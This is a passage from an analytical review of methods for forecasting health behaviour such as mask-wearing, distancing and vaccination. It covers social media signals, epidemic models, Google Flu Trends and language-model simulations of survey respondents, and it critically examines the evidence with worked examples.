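*Mining Online Social Media to Drive Psychologically Valid Agent Models* (2021) describes how the team applied the model to real places, using online media to find out what people there had been reading and thinking. The team modelled mask-wearing in California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. One analysis of tweets used hashtags to separate support for masks from opposition, and a second used language processing to extract beliefs and attitudes from the text. The team took the remaining inputs from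 polls and epidemic data. The agents then made their decisions, and the team compared the predicted mask-wearing with the real figures for 2020 and 2021. According to COVID Information Commons' *Award Abstract #2033390*, the wider aim was to forecast COVID-19 cases, with the agents as one part of an epidemic model.

Pirolli and colleagues summarise the four-state test without giving its errors or a baseline. Their summary shows that tweets can be used as input to a model of this kind, but not that they improve its predictions.

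The follow-up, *Prediction of U.S. daily mask wearing and social distancing* (Teng, Pirolli and colleagues, 2025), extended the model to all 50 states from April 2020 to March 2021. It ran Granger tests on every series that changed over time, with delays of one to 30 days and a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The social media series did not pass the test for mask wearing or distancing. Those series covered only April to November 2020, which may have made a real effect harder to detect.

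The final mask model therefore left them out. A survey measure of illness in people's households and communities explained 22% of the variation in mask-wearing. Adding Donald Trump's 2016 vote share in each state raised this to 75%, and the full model, with six variables and self-efficacy, explained 93%. The best model of distancing explained 62% of the variation in distancing. Vote share does not change from day to day, so it can show which states have more mask-wearing but not when people there will start or stop wearing masks.

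Teng and colleagues used a rolling-origin test, but it was closer to a nowcast than a forecast, because the model used the same day's illness figure to predict mask-wearing. Its typical error for masks was 3 percentage points. The team did not compare this with the error from repeating the previous day's value, a baseline that would probably have been hard to beat. In the early months the main survey took place only about every three weeks, and the team filled in the days between with straight lines. If mask-wearing rose by 6 points between two surveys, the filled-in series would rise by about 0.3 points a day, so repeating yesterday's value would miss by only that much. The straight lines also depend on the later survey, which a forecaster would not yet have.

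Agents need richer platform data than the daily counts a time series can use, because the team has to read each post for its attitude and assign it to a state. Porcher and Renault had about 77 located tweets about distancing per state per day. If half of them were supportive, that share would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points from chance alone.

When the feed stops, the agents keep their memories and the model keeps producing predictions. The old messages all lose weight, and the differences between them shrink. In the example above, the two messages had weights of 1 and 0.5. After 25 days without new messages, the weights would be 0.20 and 0.19, so the agent would treat the two almost equally. Cases and polls could still change its decisions, but it would have no information about a campaign against masks that began after the feed stopped. The 50-state model would not be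 affected if X closed its data, but it may have depended on Facebook, because its illness survey appears to be the one that recruited people there.

### Posts inside an epidemic model

Epidemic models usually divide the population into compartments, such as people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how many move from one to the next each day. Behaviour enters through the contact rate. Sooknanan and Comissiong (2020), in *Trending on Social Media*, review ways to make that rate respond to the media. One version is

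new infections per day = β × e^(−αT) × S × I / N

S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected and N the total population. β is the rate of infectious contact when people behave normally. T is the number of tweets about the disease, and α measures how much each tweet reduces contact. The model multiplies β by e^(−αT), so if αT is 0.5, β is multiplied by 0.61 and contact falls by 39%.

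Most of the older models in the review do not use social media posts. They replace T with I, assuming that people become more careful as infections rise because the media report them. The shape of that response is largely a guess. Suppose two functions both halve contact when 35 people per 100,000 are infected. At 10 per 100,000, an exponential function like the one above cuts contact by 18%, while a function of the form 1 / (1 + mI²), designed for a public that is slow to react, cuts it by 8%. Sooknanan and Comissiong cite a comparison by Collinson and Heffernan in which the choice of function affected the height and date of the peak and the total number of infections.

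Posts could replace some of this guesswork. Pawelek and colleagues fitted a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic to the percentage of tweets with phrases such as "have flu". The model reproduced the peaks in both tweets and infections, but its predicted peak in tweets came later, so they concluded that Twitter was more useful for following an outbreak than for early warning. Mitchell and Ross used similar tweets to measure how much people engaged with news of the disease, and derived a function that generally fitted surveillance data better than standard functions.

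Sooknanan and Mays's *Harnessing social media in the modelling of pandemics* describes a COVID-19 model by Kumar and colleagues. It uses the daily number of tweets containing words such as "corona" and "quarantine" from March to July 2020. In the model, people who see the tweets move into an "aware" compartment and have fewer contacts.

None of these models measures behaviour directly. The modellers choose α to match the case counts, but infections can also fall for other reasons, such as warmer weather or a shrinking number of susceptible people. A model can therefore fit the counts well even if its assumed change in behaviour is wrong. Comparing the implied drop in contact with mobility data would be a much stronger test, and the most important one for predicting behaviour.

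Sooknanan and Comissiong also point out that tweets can make people less careful. Huo and Zhang's model accounts for this by changing the factor to e^(−αT₁ + δT₂), where T₁ counts tweets with positive information about influenza and T₂ counts those with negative information. With 10 positive and 4 negative tweets, and α and δ both 0.05, contact falls by 26%, instead of 39% with the positive tweets alone. This model requires a classifier to separate the two groups and has one more coefficient to estimate.

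Another difficulty is that simple epidemic models assume everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but social media users are younger than the population. A model based on their tweets therefore assumes that people who never saw a tweet are just as cautious. Sooknanan and Mays see some benefit in the bias, since young people have the most contacts and modellers particularly need to know what they do. They warn that people often don't do what they intend, but still suggest adjusting transmission models with figures such as the share of American tweets about masks that opposed them, which one study put at 10%. That would be risky without a correction, because Canadians who tweeted about health measures differed so much from those who did not.

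News coverage can also raise the number of tweets without changing what people do. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches, overestimated it by more than 50% in two seasons. According to Sooknanan and Mays, one likely reason is that media reports led healthy people to search. In an epidemic model, a similar surge of tweets would lower the contact rate and make the forecast too optimistic.

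The platform data this design needs can be as little as one number a day for the whole country, which even a small sample could supply. Looking ahead is harder, because the equation needs the number of tweets on future days. Modellers therefore often add a second equation:

change in T per day = μ × I − μ₀ × T

In this model, the number of tweets, T, increases with the number of infected people at a rate μ and fades at a rate μ₀. Once the team has estimated the coefficients, the model can run without new tweets. But T then depends only on past infections, so it adds no information, and the model again assumes that people respond to infections in a fixed way. If the public grew tired of restrictions and began to meet again while cases were still high, the model would continue to predict caution. The modellers would discover the mistake only when the extra infections appeared in the case counts.

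## How well have the forecasts held up?

Vaccination is the best behaviour for testing forecasts, because health authorities record almost every dose. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Awareness and Aftermath*, Sattar and Arifuzzaman (2021) projected how many Americans would have received a vaccine by July 2021. Their paper appeared on 30 June, before the outcome was known.

The same paper analyses about 1.2 million tweets about vaccines but does not use them in its projection. The pair fitted the projection to daily counts of vaccinated people from March to 26 May, compiled by the website Our World in Data, and extended the series by up to 60 days. The projection therefore shows how well a forecast can do without social media data. The table compares it with the CDC's count, rounded to whole points.

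| Share of all Americans | Count on 26 May | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dose by 4 July | 50% | 57.6% | 55% |
| At least one dose by 25 July | 50% | 62.4% | 57% |
| Fully vaccinated by 25 July | 40% | 48% | 49% |

The projection of full vaccination was almost exactly right, but it was the easier one to make. Half of Americans had already had a first dose by 26 May, and most of them would have the second within weeks. Assuming that they would all return for it would have given a projection of 50%, which is just as close.

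For first doses, which depend on new people deciding to get vaccinated, the projected rise over the 60 days was 12 points, but the actual rise was 7. The projection still did slightly better than repeating the May figure, which would have missed by 7 points instead of 5.

The way the pair chose their method may have contributed to the error. Of the seven methods they tried, a random forest had the smallest errors. But its forecast was almost flat, because a random forest averages past values and cannot predict anything above the highest value in its training data. They rejected it in favour of methods that got the direction of change right every time. A running total of vaccinated people never falls, so any method that always predicts a rise passes that test, however steep the predicted rise.

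The error mattered because President Biden had set a target of 70% of adults with at least one dose by 4 July. Sattar and Arifuzzaman projected 73.5%, and wrote that a lower figure would have been a sign to put more effort into the campaign. The actual figure was about 67%, and the country reached 70% only in early August. Part of the error arose because they divided the number of vaccinated people by the number of adults, although teenagers could already get vaccinated. Daghriri, Proctor and Matthews (2022), in *Evolution of Select Epidemiological Modeling and the Rise of Population Sentiment Analysis*, link the slowdown to hesitancy, which affected as many as one in five Americans.

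The tweets would probably not have warned of the slowdown. For every vaccine, 20% to 25% of tweets were positive and about 10% negative, which the researchers found reassuring. The tweets were in English and came from around the world, and the two programs used to classify their sentiment sometimes disagreed. On 13 April, when news broke of blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, one program showed a much higher peak of negative tweets than the other.

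### Did tweets improve vaccination forecasts?

*Using COVID-19 Vaccine Attitudes on Twitter to Improve Vaccine Uptake Forecast Models* (Sigalo, 2023) added tweets to forecasts of the share of people with at least one vaccine dose. The study used 59,687 tweets about vaccines from eight large American metropolitan areas, collected from Twitter's 1% stream between January and May 2021. A language model sorted them by sentiment and emotion. Sigalo made forecasts from past vaccination alone, then added one measure from the tweets. The models were trained on data up to 12 April and tested on the following 38 days.

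The error was as much as 83% lower when tweets were added, but the detailed results suggest another explanation for the drop. The errors below are root mean square errors.

| Measure added to past vaccination | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.15 | 4.77 |
| Share of joyful tweets | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| Share of negative tweets | 0.69 | 1.88 |
| Number of tweets per 100,000 people | 0.71 | 1.83 |
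| Average number of likes | 0.69 | 4.76 |
| Average number of retweets | 4.14 | 1.88 |
| Share of tweets expressing trust | 4.15 | 1.87 |

In Los Angeles, 13 of the 15 measures brought the error down to about 0.7, and the other two left it at about 4.1. Joy and negative sentiment helped equally. If the tweets contained real information about vaccination, some measures should have helped a little and others a lot. In New York, only about 0.1% of tweets expressed trust, perhaps two of the 2,231 listed for the city, yet including this measure cut the error by more than half.

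The likely cause is the software, which chose the form of each model automatically. Adding almost any variable can make it choose a different form, such as one that continues the recent trend in another way. If so, most of the 83% came from a poor baseline, and a better baseline without tweets might have done as well. Sigalo repeated the test with another sentiment tool and with a neural network. Tweets still improved most of the baselines, though the errors were larger.

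Two other problems make the result hard to rely on. Sigalo does not mention delaying the tweet measures or forecasting them, so the models presumably used tweets from the same days they were predicting, which would make this a nowcast rather than a forecast. The paper also lists identical tweet and user counts for Atlanta and Phoenix, and again for Chicago and Washington, so some of the counts must be wrong. In a study that Sigalo cites, web searches reduced a vaccination model's error by 9.1%, which is a more believable gain.

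Many other studies report only the correlation between tweets and vaccinations. The approach goes back to the 2009 influenza pandemic, when Khandelwal and Salathé classified 477,768 tweets about the H1N1 vaccine. Their sentiment measure correlated with the CDC's estimates of vaccination rates, according to *Computational Intelligence-Based Model for Exploring Individual Perception on SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*. In *Modeling Behavior and Vaccine Hesitancy Using Twitter-Derived US Population Sentiment*, Daghriri, Proctor and colleagues (2023) combined tweets with COVID-19 deaths to model daily doses in the United States from June 2021 to March 2022. They report correlations above 77% for first doses and 84% for boosters. Daily doses change slowly, so a model that repeated last week's number could also reach a high correlation.

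### Misinformation and refusal

Pierri, Perry and colleagues asked whether places with more misinformation online have more people who refuse vaccination. In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal* (2022), they used 55 million tweets about vaccines from January to March 2021 and located about 1.67 million of the users by state. They counted a tweet as misinformation if it linked to a website on a list of unreliable sources, then averaged each user's share of such tweets by state and county.

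States with more misinformation gave fewer doses per person in the week of 19 to 25 March (a correlation of –0.49). The link remained after adjustment for politics, income, age and other factors. Misinformation and the Republican share of the vote together explained nearly half of the variation between states. The difference between the least and the most misinformation corresponded to about 20% fewer vaccinations.

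For counties, the team compared misinformation with hesitancy instead of doses, using hesitancy data from the Facebook survey that overestimated vaccine uptake. In the 548 counties with enough data, hesitancy rose with misinformation mainly where most people voted Democratic. In Republican counties, hesitancy was already around 30%, and the team suggests it may have reached a ceiling there.

Pierri and colleagues also ran a Granger test and found that the past week's misinformation helped to predict a county's hesitancy two to six days later. At state level the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Both results are fits to past data, which are weaker evidence than forecasts of later weeks. Even a real lead of a few days would have had limited value in 2021, because the Facebook survey produced new results every day.

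The team says its results do not establish causation. People who distrust vaccines are probably also more likely to share misinformation about them, so both could reflect the same attitudes.

*A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* (Dong, Nixon and Gardner, 2024) later used the team's Twitter measure and found no significant association between misinformation and the share of people in a county who had received no dose by 15 December 2021. The misinformation analysis covered 855 counties. The Republican vote share had the strongest association with staying unvaccinated, followed by household income.

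The two studies do not strictly contradict each other. Pierri and colleagues measured what people in those counties said early in the rollout, whereas Dong and colleagues measured what people had done nine months later and controlled for more factors, including television viewing. Misinformation may have delayed some vaccinations without preventing them. But a forecaster estimating eventual vaccine uptake should give more weight to the later study, because it measured actual vaccinations. The misinformation measure also varied little. On average, 0.39% of a county's vaccine tweets linked to unreliable sites, so a few active users could change its figure considerably.

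### Studies that claim a cause

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024), in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, estimate that antivaccine tweets caused about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021 (range 572,000 to 926,000). Their analysis covered 26 million tweets that they could assign to a county, of which a classifier with an F1 score of 0.74 marked 2.2 million as antivaccine. Two of the three had also worked on the study by Pierri and colleagues.

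Their model divides the people in each county who have not been infected or vaccinated into those willing and those unwilling to get a vaccine. If α is the unwilling share, then

change in α per day = (γₑ × E + γₚ) × (1 − α)

E is the county's exposure to antivaccine tweets over the previous eight days, γₑ is the effect of that exposure, and γₚ covers every other reason for becoming unwilling. Only willing people get vaccinated, so a rise in α slows the rollout. If a county has 50,000 unvaccinated people, 60% of them willing, and 1% of the willing get a dose each day, it gives 300 doses a day. If the willing share falls to 58%, it gives 290. The team estimated the coefficients from county records of vaccinations and cases, and found γₑ was clearly above zero.

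To estimate exposure, the team used retweets as a map of who reads whom:

Eᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ(Wᵢⱼ × Tⱼ) / ΣⱼWᵢⱼ

Nᵢ is the population of county i, Tⱼ is the number of antivaccine tweets from county j, and Wᵢⱼ is the number of times users in county i retweeted COVID-19 tweets from county j. If people in Ohio mostly retweet people in Florida, antivaccine tweets from Florida count heavily towards Ohio's exposure.

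The team tried to rule out other explanations. Their model lets each county start with its own level of unwillingness, and lets unwillingness grow for reasons unrelated to Twitter. When the team shuffled the exposure figures between counties, the effect disappeared. The retweet map also did not match a map of Facebook friendships, which makes it less likely that the effect came from Facebook.

However, the formula could produce a false effect because it divides a weighted average of tweet counts by the county's own population. If two counties retweet the same places in the same proportions, but one has 20,000 people and the other 200,000, the smaller county's exposure is ten times as high. Dong and colleagues note that vaccination was substantially lower in rural areas, for reasons that include education and a lower perceived risk from the virus. The model allows for a different starting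 level in each county, but assumes that the other causes of unwillingness grow at the same rate everywhere. If unwillingness grew faster in small counties for some other reason, the model could wrongly attribute the difference to the tweets. Shuffling the exposure figures would also remove this false effect, so the shuffling test does not rule it out.

The study by Bollenbacher and colleagues provides little evidence about forecasting, even if its estimate of the effect is right. They show that their model predicts left-out data points better than a model in which nobody is ever unwilling, but the useful comparison would be with a model that includes unwilling people but no tweets. They also tested the model on individual data points rather than on future weeks.

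The team estimates that the tweets made 750,000 Americans unwilling to be vaccinated, less than 3% of the roughly 27 million who became unwilling during those months. It also estimates that the tweets led to at least 29,000 cases and 430 deaths. These totals seem slightly too high because they include all the cases and deaths expected among 750,000 unvaccinated people, and the team says vaccination would have prevented only about 93% of them. Counting only the preventable ones gives about 27,000 cases and 400 deaths.

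Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook with an experiment, which gives stronger evidence of a cause. According to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. From these results they predicted the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook users saw between January and March 2021, and multiplied each effect by the number of views.

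False claims were the most persuasive, lowering intentions to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received only 8.7 million views, compared with 2.7 billion for all links about vaccines. That is about 0.04 views for each of 233 million American users, which implies an average drop of about 0.06 points (0.04 × 1.5), close to the published 0.05. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw the most prominent one, a true *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination.

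This is a serious problem for anyone who uses misinformation to forecast behaviour. Pierri and colleagues counted links to unreliable websites, so their measure would have missed the *Tribune* story, as would a classifier that looks for false claims.

The experiment measured intentions, and the effect on behaviour is much less certain. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports Allen's "back-of-the-envelope estimate" that about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated without the unflagged stories. A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users would be 5.3 million people, so Allen seems to assume that a little over half of them would have acted on their intentions. The effect of reading one headline in a survey may also fade, or may not add up over dozens of headlines in a real news feed.

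### Google Flu Trends

The best-documented failure in the field is Google Flu Trends, which tracked illness rather than behaviour. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from searches how many visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness. The CDC collected that figure from doctors, but published it with a delay of one to two weeks.

*Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, explains how Google built the system. Google took 50 million common searches and counted how often people in each state made them. It then tested how well each search matched the CDC's past figures and kept the best 45. The final equation was simple:

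log odds of a visit being for influenza-like illness = a + b × log odds of a search being one of the 45

Google fitted its equation for estimating flu activity to data from 2003 to 2007, then tested it on the 2007–08 season, after the period used for fitting. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*.

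Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google updated the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) compared both versions with the CDC's figures in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* and found that the new one followed the second wave better. In the 2012–13 season, the system put the peak three weeks late and greatly overestimated its height. Its estimate in February 2013 was more than double the CDC's figure, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

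The method of choosing searches was one weakness. With 50 million candidates and only a few years of data, some searches were bound to match the influenza curve by chance, and others because people make them mostly in winter. Such searches work well until an outbreak comes at an unusual time, as the first H1N1 wave did in spring. The target was also imprecise, because only 20% to 70% of people with influenza-like illness test positive for influenza during the season.

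Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) name two further causes. One is "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace ordinary data collection. The other is "algorithm dynamics", changes to the search engine that alter what people type. A search engine that starts to suggest related health searches will record more of them, even if no more people are ill. News coverage of influenza had a similar effect.

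The errors were also mostly in the same direction. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and the end of their study, according to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*. The article adds that the estimates were no better than a forecast based on the CDC's figures, even though those figures were two weeks old.

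Estimates that are consistently too high or too low are easy to correct. Suppose Flu Trends estimated 5% two weeks ago, and the CDC now reports that the figure for that week was 2.5%. If Flu Trends gives 6% this week, a sensible correction is to halve it to 3%. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the delayed CDC data and regularly readjusting it would have been substantially more accurate than either source alone. They write that the system could have largely corrected itself this way.

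A forecaster of vaccination could make the same correction every week, because registers keep supplying new figures. Forecasts of mask-wearing and distancing are harder to correct. The main mask survey in the study by Teng and colleagues initially took place about every three weeks, so an error could grow unnoticed between surveys. For behaviour that nobody surveys regularly, such as visits between households, a forecaster might never notice the error.

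### Does an online signal add to a baseline?

The largest test of this question used daily COVID-19 case reports from American counties. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested five signals drawn from medical insurance claims, the Facebook survey's questions on symptoms, and Google searches. None came from the text of posts. For each signal, the team compared a model that used only past cases with the same model plus the signal. They gave the models only the data available on each forecast date, because health departments often revise their figures later.

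All five signals improved the forecasts overall, but the gains were generally largest when cases were flat or falling. Only one signal, based on Google searches, seemed particularly helpful when cases were rising, which is when health authorities most need a warning. The model without any signals was already competitive with many of the leading COVID-19 forecasts.

The Facebook survey helped to forecast cases despite its bias on vaccination. A model can correct for a constant bias if it learns from past weeks how the signal relates to the outcome. For the same reason, the CDC data would have improved Flu Trends. Al-Garadi and colleagues, in one of the reviews that Giancotti and colleagues examined, concluded that social networks will probably never replace traditional disease surveillance and work best alongside it.

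The equivalent test for behaviour would compare vaccination forecasts made with and without signals from posts, across hundreds of regions, using only the data available when each forecast was made. Sigalo's study covers eight areas and 38 days, and would need many more of both, as well as a better baseline, to provide such a test.

### Changes in language and users

Even a signal that passes such a test can stop working because of drift, a change over time in how people post or in the platform itself. In early 2020 nobody used the word "Pfizer" in a tweet to discuss a COVID-19 vaccine, but a year later the name alone usually identified the subject. Sigalo warns that keywords for collecting tweets need frequent updating.

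A classifier can fail even when the keywords still find relevant posts. Müller and Salathé found that sentiment towards vaccines on Twitter fell considerably during 2020. Classifiers trained on tweets from before the pandemic would have largely missed the decline, because people had begun to discuss vaccines differently. A health department using an old classifier would have seen stable support and, without labelling new posts by hand, would have had no reason to suspect an error.

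The set of people using a platform also changes. Suppose a platform has 100 users, 20 of whom refuse vaccination, and 30 of the others leave for a rival network. The refusal rate on the platform rises from 20% to 29% (20 of 70), although nobody has changed their mind. Among those who moved to the rival network, it appears to be zero.

Salathé and Mohanty cite preliminary evidence of a similar shift since 2022, with people who left Twitter choosing their new platform partly for political reasons. Many right-leaning users stayed or moved to other networks, while an analysis of about 5 million Bluesky users found that most of the news they shared came from centre-left sources. Salathé and Mohanty recommend following several platforms at once. That helps only if the forecaster can also estimate how many people have moved between them, and platforms rarely publish such figures. Even a team that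 can pay for the data should therefore refit a model built on 2021 Twitter data before applying it to X today.

Events can also change how people respond to the same information. In the summer of 2021, the Delta variant caused a new rise in infections and deaths, and vaccinations in the United States rose again after months of decline. A model fitted to the spring data could not have predicted how strongly people would react to a variant that was still rare there.

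### Forecasts that change behaviour

A published forecast of vaccination may affect how many people get vaccinated, because the government may respond to it. In the United States, disappointing uptake led to vaccine mandates, according to Daghriri and colleagues' 2022 review. If a health department forecasts 60% coverage, introduces a mandate in response and coverage reaches 66%, the forecast is six points too low. That error alone is a poor measure of the forecast, which may have accurately estimated coverage without the mandate and was useful because it prompted one.

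People may also respond directly to a forecast. A forecast that most of the neighbourhood will get vaccinated could persuade hesitant people that vaccination is normal, or convince them that they can safely skip it because others will protect them. The effect on stockpiling is easier to guess, since a forecast of empty shelves gives people a good reason to stock up.

Posts about a forecast can also distort later forecasts made from posts. News that a region is forecast to miss its vaccination target would produce thousands of posts about vaccination there, which the model would count the following week. Campaigners who knew that a ministry was monitoring posts could post more to make opposition look larger than it is.

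Forecasters can reduce these problems by stating which policies they assume will be in place and recording any that change before the outcome. To measure the effect of publication, a health department could publish local forecasts for a random half of its districts and withhold the rest until the outcomes are known. If the published forecasts were less accurate, the difference would show how much publication had changed behaviour. Districts without a published forecast might respond too late, a risk that would be hard to justify in a serious outbreak but reasonable in an ordinary influenza season.

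## Can language models stand in for missing data?

If a team cannot get posts, it can ask a language model how people would behave. The team describes a person, such as a 45-year-old office worker who lives with a partner, along with the state of the epidemic and the rules in force, and asks what that person would do this week. It repeats the question for hundreds of imagined people whose mix of ages and circumstances matches the population, then adds up the answers. Researchers call these people simulated respondents, or digital twins if each one copies a real survey participant.

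Using a language model to simulate people is quite different from using one to classify posts, because no real person has written anything. The method needs no platform data, and a team can apply it to rules that no government has tried yet. But its only information about the present is what the team puts in the prompt. If a rumour about a vaccine spreads this week and the team doesn't know about it, the simulated people won't react to it.

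Pirolli and colleagues simulated mask wearers using psychologists' equations for memory and choice. A language model instead generates its answers from patterns in its training text, which makes it more flexible but much harder to check.

### How GABLE works

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GABLE (Generative Adaptive Behavioral Layer for Epidemics), a system tested on COVID-19 in France. GABLE starts from contact diaries that people filled in for a French survey before the pandemic. Each participant listed everyone they had met face to face on one day, with each person's age and where they met (home, work, school, public transport, leisure or elsewhere). The team used 650 weekday diaries, from 211 children, 76 adolescents, 211 adults under 65 and 152 older people.

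For each week of the epidemic, the team gave a language model one diary at a time and asked which contacts would still take place. The prompt included the participant's age, the rules in force and how long they had lasted, the latest epidemic figures, and whether schools were on holiday. The team told the model to work out the person's ordinary day from the diary, including whether they could work from home, and then to consider each contact separately. The prompt listed reasons to give up a contact, such as a legal ban or a worsening epidemic, and reasons to keep it, such as a loss of income, someone who needs care, or tiredness with the restrictions.

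One diary in the paper belongs to a 45-year-old with eight contacts: two at home, two at work, two in shops or other public places, one on public transport and one during a leisure activity. If the model kept the two at home, one at work and one in a shop, this person's contacts would fall to four. Two fixed rules then adjust the model's answers. Contacts that happened only at school drop to zero in the holidays, and contacts at home cannot fall below a minimum, because people who live together keep meeting.

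The team then averaged the remaining contacts to produce a contact matrix, a table of how many people from each age group a person in a given group meets per day. GABLE uses four age groups, so the table has 16 entries. Some pairs of entries describe the same meetings from both sides, and a small survey will not give matching figures. Suppose 30 million adults each report one contact a day with older people, or 30 million in total, while 10 million older people each report two a day with adults, or 20 million. The team would take the average, 25 million, which is 0.83 per adult and 2.5 per older person.

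The matrix goes into an epidemic model. In simplified form, a susceptible person in age group i becomes infected at the rate

λᵢ = β × α × Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ × share of group j that is infectious)

Mᵢⱼ is the number of people in group j whom a person in group i meets each day, and β measures how easily the disease spreads per contact. The team chose the correcting factor α so that the model matched past hospital admissions. Because α multiplies every Mᵢⱼ equally, it can correct the total number of contacts but not who meets whom.

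The epidemic model then calculates hospital admissions for the coming week. These figures go into the next prompt, and the language model processes all the diaries again, so a four-week forecast needs 2,600 answers. If projected admissions rise, the simulated people should give up more contacts, which slows the rise. Older epidemic models represent this response with an equation chosen in advance.

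### How accurate were the forecasts?

The team first used GABLE to reconstruct the period from March 2020 to July 2021 with three small language models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini. Average contacts fell from 12.7 a day before the pandemic to between 3.2 and 3.7 in the first lockdown, depending on the model. An estimate based on mobility data gave 3.4. The team had no survey of real contacts over the same period to check these estimates against, so both could be wrong.

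The team used only GPT-4o mini for the forecasts. It made one forecast in each of 13 consecutive weeks, starting with the week of 14 September 2020, and each covered the following four weeks. The language model received only the rules and admissions known when each forecast was made. The team scored the forecasts against hospital admissions with the weighted interval score, in which lower is better.

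Each forecast consists of a median and 11 ranges around it, from a narrow one that should contain the outcome 10% of the time to a wide one that should contain it 98% of the time. The score penalises a median far from the outcome, wide ranges, and ranges that miss the outcome. With a single 80% range, it would be

score = (½ × |outcome − median| + 0.1 × width of range + distance outside range) / 1.5

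Suppose the median is 10,000 admissions a week and the range runs from 8,000 to 13,000. If the outcome is 11,000, the score is (500 + 500 + 0) / 1.5, or 667. If the outcome is 15,000, the score is (2,500 + 500 + 2,000) / 1.5, or 3,333. The score for a single-number forecast with no range is the absolute difference between that number and the outcome.

GABLE's mean score was 1,298. The same epidemic model using mobility data scored 2,443, and three statistical methods that used only past admissions scored between 3,047 and 4,148. GABLE beat the mobility version on 11 of the 13 dates. Its advantage came from the later weeks of the forecast. One week ahead, it scored about the same as the best statistical method (782 against 781).

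This is a good result for forecasts of hospital admissions, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict behaviour. The mobility version kept contacts fixed for all four weeks because future mobility data were unavailable, while GABLE could adjust contacts for rising admissions and the autumn school holidays, whose dates were known in advance. A fairer comparison would have used a model that combined mobility data with the school calendar and a simple rule, such as a fixed percentage fall in contacts whenever admissions double. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model. All 13 dates also fall in a single wave in one country.

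GABLE's largest errors were in its forecasts from the weeks beginning 12 and 26 October, just before a second national lockdown. The team assumed that the rules in force on the forecast date would continue, so GABLE projected too many contacts and admissions. Projected contacts were 1.51 and 1.38 times the model's own later estimates, which accounted for the lockdown. When rules changed little, the projections and later estimates differed by less than 3% for the first two weeks.

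In another test, the team gave GABLE the rules that France introduced but not the later admissions. The average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead, and the four-week projections were on average 12% too low. A health ministry knows its own plans, so it could use GABLE to compare options. GABLE projected 46% more admissions over four weeks if France had kept its late-October rules instead of locking down. It also compared closing schools with relaxing the lockdown a week later, two options with the same average score on an index of how strict the rules are. Closing schools cut simulated contacts by 16%, while the later relaxation cut them by 3%. No data can confirm these differences, because France did not take either option.

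### Simulated behaviour compared with surveys

Two other studies from 2026 compared simulated behaviour with what people reported. In *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 11 precautions in Beijing, including wearing a mask in lifts, washing hands after coming home, disinfecting parcels and avoiding frozen food. They gave GPT-4o each respondent's age, sex, education and job, a description of the epidemic and local controls, and how worried the respondent said they were. GPT-4o then estimated how likely the respondent was to take each precaution. The team averaged ten runs, converted the results to a five-point scale from "never" to "always", and compared them with surveys from December 2020 and August 2021.

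The simulation matched the December survey on eight of the 11 precautions with no examples of real behaviour in the prompt, and on nine when a third of the respondents were included as examples. When the team used the December answers as examples for August, the simulation matched on seven precautions under all three levels of local control, but failed on both precautions that involved masks.

The standard for a match was low. Chen and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and accepted any result with a p-value above 0.001. With 120 people in each group, a gap of up to about 25 percentage points would pass, so a survey in which 50% of people always wore a mask could match a simulation in which 26% did. The August survey had only 120 respondents, split between three levels of control, so even larger gaps could pass there.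 The reported accuracy of 72.7% is the share of comparisons that matched, eight out of 11, and not the share of people whose behaviour the model predicted correctly.

*Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (Marciaga, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer target, vaccination against influenza. It uses FluPaths, a survey that questioned a panel of American adults repeatedly from 2016. Each round can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the team wanted to know whether simulated answers could supplement the survey.

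The researchers first asked models to invent ten people at a time and state whether each got vaccinated in each of eight influenza seasons, with no survey data in the prompt. The true vaccination rate in the survey was 56.8%, and every model overestimated it. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it mentioned that older people, people with chronic illnesses and people in severe influenza seasons are more likely to get vaccinated, but didn't mention any group that is less likely to. Most models still overestimated the rate when the researchers added real respondents' answers and how strongly each answer correlated with vaccination.

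A third method worked better. The team split respondents into those with mostly positive and those with mostly negative views of vaccination, then gave the models a description of each group and a few real respondents from it as examples. The simulated rates broadly followed the survey over three autumns, though all four models still gave rates that were too high in 2019. The table shows the group with negative views, which matters most for forecasting refusal.

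| Vaccinated, among people with negative views | Autumn 2017 | Autumn 2018 | Autumn 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 42% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% | 38% | 38% |
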